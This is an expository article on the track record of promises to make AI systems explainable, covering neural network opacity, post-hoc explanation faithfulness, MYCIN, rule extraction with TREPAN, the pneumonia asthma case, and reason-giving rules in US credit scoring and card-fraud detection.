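# The track record of promises that AI systems would be explained after they were deployed

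## What was promised, and how a promise can be judged

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which people can find out why a system produced a particular output. When people write a program rule by rule, someone can usually trace an answer back to the rule behind it. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is instead a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a training program adjusts the numbers in that chain (the "weights") until the outputs are right. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, and reading them does not reveal why the network answers as it does. Alan Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (reprinted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

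Builders and funders of AI have often promised that more research will explain how the systems work. Meanwhile, lenders, hospitals and software companies have put the systems to use. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a programme on explainable AI, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has set a goal for 2027. Such promises can be checked against the record, but "explained" has meant several different things, and a promise kept in one sense can be broken in another.

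### Why a network is opaque when every number is in view

Doctors use a points table called CHADS2 to estimate a patient's risk of stroke. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces it as a typical risk score. A panel of experts chose the table's five rows.

| The patient has | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Age of 75 or over | 1 |
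| Diabetes | 1 |
| A previous stroke or "mini-stroke" | 2 |

The estimated risk is 1.9% for a total of 0, 4.0% for 2, 8.5% for 4, and 18.2% for the maximum of 6. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the estimate is 8.5%. Without the earlier stroke, it would be 4.0%. Anyone can do this sum at the bedside, see which facts determined the answer, and notice what the table leaves out, such as smoking. This is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form for a person to read how it reaches its output.

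Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that sorts photographs, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and its makers can print every one and record every intermediate result. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

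An AI system is opaque when people can see its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them, even with full access to its code and numbers. Mihály Héder, writing in *ERCIM News*, questions calling something a black box when every detail of it can be inspected. He prefers the term "epistemic opacity" because people lack understanding. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They use "opacity" to mean concealment, so the disagreement is mostly about the word.

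Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could reduce a network's millions of weights to a short table. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although 255,168 different games are possible, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go. Engineers can shrink networks that recognise everyday objects, but not easily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot understand the smaller versions either. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that this is because the world itself is full of detail. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and no formula generates such facts. If they are right, a short and complete explanation of a capable network may not exist. This is a conjecture, though, and they allow that such a network may one day prove understandable. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, at least about regularities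 in how networks learn.

Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that people use "black box" both for models that are too complicated to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner released it. Releasing the weights of a large network would end the secrecy but do little to make the network understandable. Commercial chatbots tend to have both problems. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) notes that their owners do not let outsiders inspect the weights, and that most people could not interpret the raw values anyway. A promise of "transparency" is therefore ambiguous, since a company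 might keep it by publishing files that nobody can interpret.

### Explanations added afterwards, and whether they are true

To get an explanation from machine learning, developers can either use an interpretable model or keep an opaque one and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) associates transparent models with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanations with the question "what else can the model tell me?"

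A post-hoc explanation may be useful and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the output, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Rudin gives an example from rearrest prediction. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in US data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear "the model predicts your arrest because you are black", even though race was never an input.

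Nor does it settle the matter that people find an explanation helpful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a language system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words. When its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their decisions improve, yet every highlight is false as a description of how the system works. For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. They would also test models that are said to be interpretable by design, because that label is only a claim until someone has checked it. (CHADS2 passes easily: the user does the whole calculation.)

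Rudin argues that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time should not be trusted when the stakes are high, because it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies and so loses something. They call perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. This graded standard is fairer for judging promises, because an absolute standard would count every promise of post-hoc explanation as broken from the start. But the graded standard can be applied only if somebody has measured how faithful the explanation is.

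### Four things people mean by "explained"

A borrower who is refused a loan wants the reasons for that decision. Rudin's example is a notice that the loan would have been approved if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. A lender can find this out by rerunning the model with different figures, without examining its inner workings. The borrower learns something about one application, but not how the model treats other applicants or how often it is wrong.

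A hospital choosing a diagnostic system worries instead about when the system will fail. Testing can show this, especially external validation, which tests the model on people or sites that played no part in building it. Ehsan and Riedl compare this knowledge to a map of the dead zones in a home's wifi, which is useful even to someone who knows no radio physics. They also describe checking a chatbot's answer by asking it a series of smaller, related questions. This made people better at deciding whether to believe the answer, although the network remained as opaque as before.

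Researchers more often want an account of the mechanism, meaning the computations that lead from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for these computations inside trained networks, has found many recognisable mechanisms in large models. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results and little agreement on a framework. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still called it largely qualitative.

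Knowing how a system works does not reveal when it fails. Anyone can read how CHADS2 turns a patient's points into a predicted stroke risk, but only counting patients can show whether 8.5% of those with four points go on to have a stroke. Ustun and Rudin use this comparison of predicted and observed risk at each score as their main test of a points table, and they warn that tables built by rule of thumb can do badly on it.

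Lastly, "explained" can mean having a theory of why the training method works. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, though they concede that no unified framework exists yet and that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. Parts of the theory are already useful. For example, one result shows how to set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. This saves a good deal of money, but it doesn't explain why the large network classified a particular photograph as a cat. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own.

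The four are easy to confuse. In a five-row table, the mechanism also supplies the reasons for every decision. A complete account of a large network's mechanism would in principle do the same, but it might be too long for anyone to follow, and a partial account may not explain the case at hand. An assurance that AI "will be explainable" can therefore be true for the borrower but false for the researcher.

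### Why research fields make promises

Sociologists have studied technological promises for decades, mostly outside AI. In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) examined a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements. An announcement of what a technology could do shapes what researchers work on, then protects their project because people feel obliged to pursue the promised result. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe a similar effect, in which promises make a new technology seem necessary.

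Promises also attract support. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that expectations draw in investors, regulators and users and tie them into shared obligations and agendas. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think this matters most before a product reaches the market, when its value is unproven and investment must be sustained. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, adds that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome.

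A confident promise is weak evidence of a coming result, because the field had reason to make it whether or not the result was coming. The promise may still be kept, and the money and talent that follow it may be what fulfils it. Brown and Michael have in mind promises about products that do not exist yet, whereas a promise to explain AI often concerns a product already in use, and may protect the decision to deploy it without waiting for an explanation.

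### Recording and grading a promise

Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, distinguishes two senses of "promise". In the everyday sense, a promise is a commitment that someone has made and can break. In the sense common in studies of technology, it is potential that seems to lie in the technology itself. Nerlich's example is a Twitter exchange about geoengineering, in which Jack Stilgoe cited David Keith's "promise" that it would be cheap and technically easy, and Keith was unsure what promise Stilgoe had in mind. Only promises in the everyday sense can be fairly judged as kept or broken. Ehsan and Riedl recall that the early vision of explainable AI was to "open" the black box, but they are describing a mood among researchers, which can't be judged in this way.

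A usable record of a promise begins with who made it and the exact words, because "we aim to" commits a speaker to less than "we will". It also includes the due date, if there was one, and what people deployed in the meantime, because a broken promise about a laboratory prototype does little harm but matters much more if the model has been used to reject loan applicants. The last entry is the outcome, and five grades are enough to describe it.

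| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The promised explanation arrived, in the sense the speaker gave it and by the due date, if any |
| Kept in a narrower form | Something of the promised kind arrived, but for fewer systems or people, or in a weaker sense of "explained" |
| Replaced by another aim | Those responsible gave up the original goal and pursued a different one |
| Missed | The time for delivery passed and the promised explanation had not arrived |
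| Not yet due | The stated date still lies ahead, as with Amodei's goal |

Strictly speaking, a promise with no date can never fail, so leaving such promises open indefinitely would make the record look better than it is. It is better to judge them by what existed when their programme ended or, if they had no programme, by what existed in late 2026. The missing date should be noted beside each verdict, so that readers who find this method harsh can set those verdicts aside.

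Tracking dated promises over time is a fairly new idea in the study of science too. In *The rise and fall of promises*, Gaillard (2024) proposes a search tool that extracts predictions and their dates from a body of texts, so that a person can then decide which were promises. Gaillard expects many promises to be broken, partly because research is uncertain and partly because scientists benefit in the short term from overpromising.

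The best-known promises about explaining AI are known because somebody quoted them, not because anyone searched for them systematically. They were often quoted by a critic pointing to a failure or a company advertising a success, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the sample. Many other promises were only implied, by a product launch or a grant title, so there are no words to quote. A count of the grades therefore cannot be used to estimate how often such promises fail. The dated cases can still be used to compare what was promised with what was delivered.

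## Expert systems and early neural networks, 1970s to 1990s

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built an expert system called MYCIN to advise physicians on serious infections and to explain its reasoning. Neural networks had no such rules to display, so by the 1990s other researchers were trying to extract rules from networks they had already trained.

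### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It tried the rules that could meet the goal, and if a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal. It prompted the physician for facts that no rule could supply.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. When the program asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN displayed Rule 037, separating the conditions already established from the one still in question. The organism was gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", rated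 0.8 where 1 is certainty, that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the rule one level higher, which used the family to identify the organism. HOW went back down the chain of reasoning to show the source of an established fact. Asked how it had established that the organism was facultative, MYCIN cited Rule 027. For the staining result, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

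The program could do this because it kept a "history tree", a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each had succeeded or failed. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. The program could also produce English easily because the rules used only 60 basic functions, each with a sentence template. The explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful because they came from the record of the steps that had produced the advice.

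Scott and colleagues wrote that, ideally, users could ask "any sort of question" about what the system knew or how it worked, and easily get a full answer that they could follow. MYCIN's builders also believed that explanations would decide whether physicians accepted such programs. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* (1984), their later account of the project, they recalled that they had largely blamed physicians' rejection of purely statistical advice programs on a lack of explanations. They admitted that they could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic.

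Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors. They rated 15 requirements for a computer adviser on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last, at −0.45. These physicians apparently cared more that an adviser could explain its decisions than that it was never wrong. But more than half had chosen to attend a course taught by people who built such systems, only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it, and none was choosing a program to work with.

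### Why MYCIN never entered clinical use

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that MYCIN's reliability and effectiveness would need further evaluation before routine clinical use. The program did well when Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) evaluated it in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected one prescription each from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, plus the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

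The evaluators rated MYCIN favourably 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the safest reading is that it prescribed about as well as the specialists on a small set of cases that a physician had picked for being hard.

MYCIN nevertheless never went into routine use, for reasons that had little to do with its advice or explanations. A physician would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. The builders also doubted that physicians felt they needed help with antibiotics. Two members of the team were leaving Stanford, money to extend the rules was hard to get, and the rest preferred to start on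 a better design. Active work stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the rules badly out of date.

The next program, ONCOCIN, helped to manage chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and took five to seven minutes at the terminal. This removed inconvenience as an obstacle to using the program, while its builders continued to work on explanation.

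### What a trace of rules leaves out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which forbade giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled knowing what all the words meant without understanding why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's WHY command could display the rule, but the program contained no justification for it.

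Clancey discovered how general the problem was when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he reported that the explanations could do surprisingly little for a student. One rule, for instance, connects steroid treatment with meningitis from *E. coli* and similar bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria already living in the body can cause an infection, but the rule omits this mechanism. MYCIN also could not explain its strategy. It considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order, but the author's reason was not recorded. Sometimes there was no reason for the order of questions, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, and this often determined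 which question came first.

Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, so they often could not supply the missing knowledge. Justifications also have no natural stopping point. The justification for the tetracycline rule, for example, leads from teeth to bones and from bones to the chemistry of the drug. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand.

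Clancey tried this out on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. A demonstration program restated each rule as part of a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the explanation was that alcoholic patients may draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weak defences. His next system, NEOMYCIN, stored the strategy for making a diagnosis separately from the medical facts, so that the program could refer to the strategy explicitly. By 1993 he thought his approach had still been too narrow, because it treated explanation as knowledge passing from an expert to a user, when in practice the two often work out an explanation together.

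The aim of answering any sort of question therefore gets the grade "kept in a narrower form". Users could find out exactly which rules had led to MYCIN's advice, but not the justification for those rules. Scott and colleagues called the aim an ideal and set no date for achieving it, and no hospital was relying on MYCIN in the meantime.

### Extracting rules from trained networks

Some early neural networks were small enough to read directly. Bau describes how the researchers who brought neural networks back into favour in 1986 examined one that distinguished symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones. They read its weights and worked out the procedure it had learned, which was correct.

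Most networks were harder to understand, and in the 1990s several groups tried to convert them into rules. *Symbolic Representation of Neural Networks* (March 1996) offered, in its abstract, an algorithm whose output would "make each prediction explicit and understandable". In his thesis, Craven (1996) tried to reduce what he saw as the main drawback of trained networks by extracting comprehensible models from them. Craven and Shavlik (1996) describe his method, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

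TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that can classify any case. It first runs the training examples through the network and records how the network classifies them, including its mistakes. It then grows a decision tree, a flow chart of questions, to reproduce those classifications. A question can test a single fact or whether a case meets a minimum number of conditions, such as two out of three.

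Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data as the branches divide, but TREPAN can generate extra cases that satisfy the tests already on a branch and have the network classify them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each new test. To decide which branch to extend, it multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those that the tree classifies differently from the network. A branch that receives 40% of cases and differs from the network on 10% of them scores 0.04, so TREPAN extends it before one that receives 5% and differs on half, which scores 0.025. The tree stops growing when every branch almost certainly contains cases of a single class, or when it has 15 tests.

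Craven and Shavlik then ran new cases through both models and counted how often the answers matched. They called this percentage "fidelity".

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising gene promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Classifying members of Congress by their votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

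Fidelity in this sense measures whether the tree and the network give the same answers, while faithfulness concerns how the network produced its answers. If two measurements rise and fall together, the network may rely on one and the tree on the other, and their answers will still match for nearly every patient. Rudin's example of a race-based explanation for a rearrest prediction shows the same mismatch.

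On the promoter task, the tree still differed from the network in one case out of seven. A short tree could also match a network on 95% of patients while omitting a condition that affects the other 5%. If the network made dangerous errors on that group, the tree would not show them. A larger tree might capture more, but Craven and Shavlik conceded that in some domains a close match might require a very large tree, which is why they limited the size. They also judged comprehensibility by counting questions and symbols, and did not test the trees on readers.

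The extracted trees could also replace the networks. On all four tasks, they were more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the C4.5 tree. If someone discarded the network and used the tree to make predictions, the tree would be an interpretable model, and any mismatch between it and the network would no longer matter.

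Craven and Shavlik called TREPAN a promising advance towards "general methods for understanding the solutions encoded by trained networks", but set no date for achieving them. Rule extraction also met this goal only in a narrower form. It produced readable approximations, and the networks in the TREPAN experiments had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. Bau writes that as datasets grew in the late 1990s, readable methods did not scale as well as some opaque ones. Two decades after TREPAN, researchers were again fitting simple models to imitate opaque ones.

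### The pneumonia study and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a hospital research project had to decide whether to use a neural network that nobody could interpret. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Rich Caruana had worked on. The researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They planned a clinical trial, and neural networks were the most accurate candidates.

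The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.77. On a second dataset, of 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

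The project was also testing a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers noticed one of its rules, which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was in the data because hospitals considered asthmatic patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission might have sent asthmatics home, denying them the treatment that had kept them alive.

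The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs. But they worried about patterns they had not seen. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So the researchers rejected the network and went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one visible weight.

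About twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with a model called a GA2M. It gives each input its own curve, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds the readings from all the curves:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Terms like the last one depend on two inputs, and a reader can view each term as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 terms for single inputs and ten for pairs. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and adding one point raises the risk to about 23%. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

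| Model | AUC | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 | No |
| LogitBoost (trees trained in sequence) | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | Yes |
| GA2M | 0.858 | Yes |

The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, but if the earlier network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression had held, it would have scored roughly 0.86, level with the GA2M. Caruana and colleagues did not report a GA2M result for the other pneumonia dataset, where the network's advantage had been much larger. They also trained a GA2M on 195,901 patients to predict hospital readmissions, and it scored 0.7833 against 0.7835 for LogitBoost. But this GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, and instead of reading through them all, they examined the six that added most to the predicted risk for each of three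 patients.

These models were additive models, a type Bau dates to 1986, before the pneumonia project chose its model. The older method of fitting them with smooth curves gave accuracy closer to that of logistic regression. Building the curves from many small decision trees improved the accuracy.

The GA2M showed the asthma pattern at once, and an expert could delete or redraw its curve. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody in the original project had noticed. The researchers had feared that the 1990s network had learned other patterns like the asthma one, and the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* states their belief that it had, about chest pain and heart disease.

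The curves did not show why the patterns existed, the same gap that Clancey had found in MYCIN's rules. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chest pain also received earlier and more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation. They were not certain why risk jumped at age 67, although retirement or a change of insurance might explain it. No one can tell from a curve alone whether it needs correcting, either. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who need to know what usually happens to asthmatics, and needs correcting only before it guides treatment.

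The project's researchers rejected the network without promising that it would later become explainable, so this case has no promise to assess. Waiting meant accepting a less accurate model, by about 0.02 on one dataset and 0.09 on the other. Understanding eventually came from a different kind of model trained on the same patients, and what the old network had learned about chest pain is still only an inference from that model.

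## Credit scoring when the law required reasons first, 1974 to 2015

The researchers on the pneumonia project chose to reject a model they could not read, but federal law required lenders in the United States to give or offer reasons whenever they turned down an applicant. This requirement began in 1977, about fifteen years before banks started buying neural networks. A lender that wanted a more complicated scoring model first had to work out how it would explain its refusals.

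When Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, the law banned credit discrimination on only two grounds, sex and marital status, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal credit opportunity (Regulation B)*. In the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to know why they were rejected. Having to give reasons was meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate. In its report on the amendments, the Senate also promised that rejected applicants would be able to "learn where and how their credit status is deficient", a passage that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan quote in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

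### What counted as a reason

A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". A lender cannot tell an applicant only that the score was too low. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and published an official commentary on them in 1985.

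The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now publishes the commentary, which covers reasons in *Comment for 1002.9*. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to it, more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe" factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. The lender must give the actual reasons even if the applicant would not see their connection with creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. If a loan officer made the decision without a scoring system, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

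These rules legally require faithfulness, but only to a limited extent. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney, Inc.* (1986), a federal court considered how brief a reason could be. The retailer had refused a credit application, and the first reason it gave was "credit bureau report/delinquent history". The judge called it a close question and would probably have found a violation without the Federal Reserve's rules, but deferred to them and ruled for the retailer.

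Congress later required lenders to disclose more about the score itself. The Federal Reserve Board's (2011) rules required a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that had lowered the score. According to the commentary, these factors do not replace the specific reasons for the refusal.

### One applicant, two lists of reasons

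A credit scorecard is a points table like CHADS2, except that more points mean a safer borrower. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built one with 16 variables. They used data that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition, covering 10,459 people who had applied for a credit line secured on their home. The scorecard predicts whether a borrower will fall more than 90 days behind within two years, and every 20 points double the odds that the borrower will not.

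The table below scores an invented applicant on five of the 16 variables. Each variable's average weights the points by the share of people who received them. For the most recent credit check, 81.3% of people got −3 points, 12.9% got 12 and 5.7% got 21, so the average is about 0.3.

| Factor and the applicant's value | Points | Maximum | Average | Lost against maximum | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
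| Last credit check: 1 month ago | −3 | 21 | 0.3 | 24 | 3.3 |
| Share of card limits in use: 70% | −13 | 8 | −0.2 | 21 | 12.8 |
| Last late payment: 6 months ago | −8 | 3 | 0.0 | 11 | 8.0 |
| Average age of accounts: 70 months | 0 | 8 | −0.1 | 8 | −0.1 |
| Accounts in good standing: 15 | 0 | 7 | −0.6 | 7 | −0.6 |

The applicant scores −24 on these factors, compared with a possible 47 and an average of about −0.5. If this is too low and the lender wants to give two reasons, it could pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the maximum, which are the recent credit check and the heavy use of card limits. It could instead pick those furthest below the average, which are the heavy use of card limits and the recent late payment. The credit check then ranks third because four people in five had one just as recently, so it hardly distinguishes this applicant from the rest.

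With four reasons, the lists differ again. The maximum method gives the age of the accounts as the fourth reason, although the applicant does slightly better than average on it. The average method gives only three reasons, because the applicant is not below average on anything else.

The commentary describes two methods, which compare the applicant with the average either for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. It also accepts any method that gives substantially similar results, but it would be hard to claim that the maximum method does so here. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use the two methods.

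The factor that counts most against an applicant can also depend on which group's average the applicant is compared with, even when the model and the applicant's record stay the same. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant who had a serious recent delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The delinquency counted most against the applicant in a comparison with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use counted most when the comparison was with people who had passed despite more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

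So a lender can know exactly how its scorecard works and still have to choose what to tell the applicant. Every reason in the two lists above is accurate, because each factor did lower the applicant's score. The lists differ because which reasons count as "principal" depends on the comparison someone picks. An applicant who misses the pass mark by one point is a difficult case for any method. Taylor (1980), in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement*, imagined such a case on a scorecard with eight factors. One more point on any of them would have reversed the decision, so all eight could count as principal reasons.

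### Card fraud, where nobody owed the customer a reason

HNC Software, a San Diego company, began in 1986 by doing neural network research on government contracts. It first used its networks to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees. In 1992 it launched Falcon, which scored card transactions for signs of fraud as they happened.

Regulation B did not prevent banks from using Falcon, because a bank that queries a purchase has not refused an application for credit. The rules generally do not treat a declined purchase as adverse action. A circular on the proposed rules from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1976) gave an early example of a purchase that would take a customer over an existing credit limit.

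American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported early results in 1993 from Mellon Bank, which had bought a system from HNC's competitor Nestor. Under Mellon's old rules, any account with more than four transactions in a day raised an alert. Staff investigated up to 1,000 transactions a day, phoned about 150 cardholders and found one fraud a week. With the network, they received about 400 alerts a day, made about 120 calls and caught four frauds a day. Colonial National Bank, which used Falcon, said its losses from counterfeit cards and cards that never reached their owners had fallen by as much as half. These figures came from satisfied customers, not controlled trials. But a system cost between $250,000 and $2 million and typically paid for itself within a year.

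Banks adopted the technology quickly. Falcon was monitoring about 25 million accounts in 1993. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. In 2001, HNC's products helped screen 85% of US credit card transactions, as BenefitsPRO reported in *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001).

Falcon eventually offered reasons, but they were for the bank's investigators. FICO, which later bought HNC, describes a component called Reason Reporter in *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* and dates the patent filing to 1996. Reason Reporter divides each input into bands and records the scores that past transactions in each band received. When a new transaction gets a high score, it reports as reasons the inputs whose bands usually went with similar scores. This is a post-hoc explanation. No law required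 it, but the vendor built it because analysts had to decide which alerts to pursue.

FICO later compared Reason Reporter with LIME, a newer method that makes small changes to the inputs and observes how the score changes. In a sample of high-scoring cases, the two methods gave the same top three reasons 11% of the time and agreed on two of the three 53% of the time. In one case LIME attributed the score to declined PINs, although the customer had none. FICO concluded that its own method was better. But its experts judged the reasons by how well they fitted the case, which tests whether the reasons are plausible, not whether they reflect how the model produced the score.

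That uncertainty was less of a problem for an investigator than for a rejected borrower. Even if the reason was wrong, the investigator could usually find out whether the purchase was genuine by calling the cardholder.

### Whether the law held back better models

The duty to give reasons may have kept neural networks out of lending. Lenders did stay with simpler models. Hetherington (2014), in *Assigning reasons for decisions based on model scores*, cites a 2007 textbook's figure that 80 to 90% of credit companies used logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. Bücker and colleagues partly attribute its popularity to regulation. Auditors know how to read it, and a lender can explain a refusal by splitting the score into its parts. They also argue that this caution leads to more loan defaults and larger reserves. Knight (2024) argues more broadly that existing law is ill-equipped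 for new financial technology and that governments should promote useful innovation under limited constraints.

The comparison with fraud is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Mellon's network replaced a crude rule about four transactions a day, whereas lenders already had statistical models. Nobody at Mellon tested the network against a fraud scorecard, so it is unclear how much of the 28-fold improvement came from using a network rather than from using statistics at all. Nestor's own vice president described a traditional statistical model as a "one-cell neural network". Fraud also suits machine learning better than lending does, because a bank can often find out within days whether a purchase was genuine, while in the FICO data a lender had to wait two years to see how a loan turned out.

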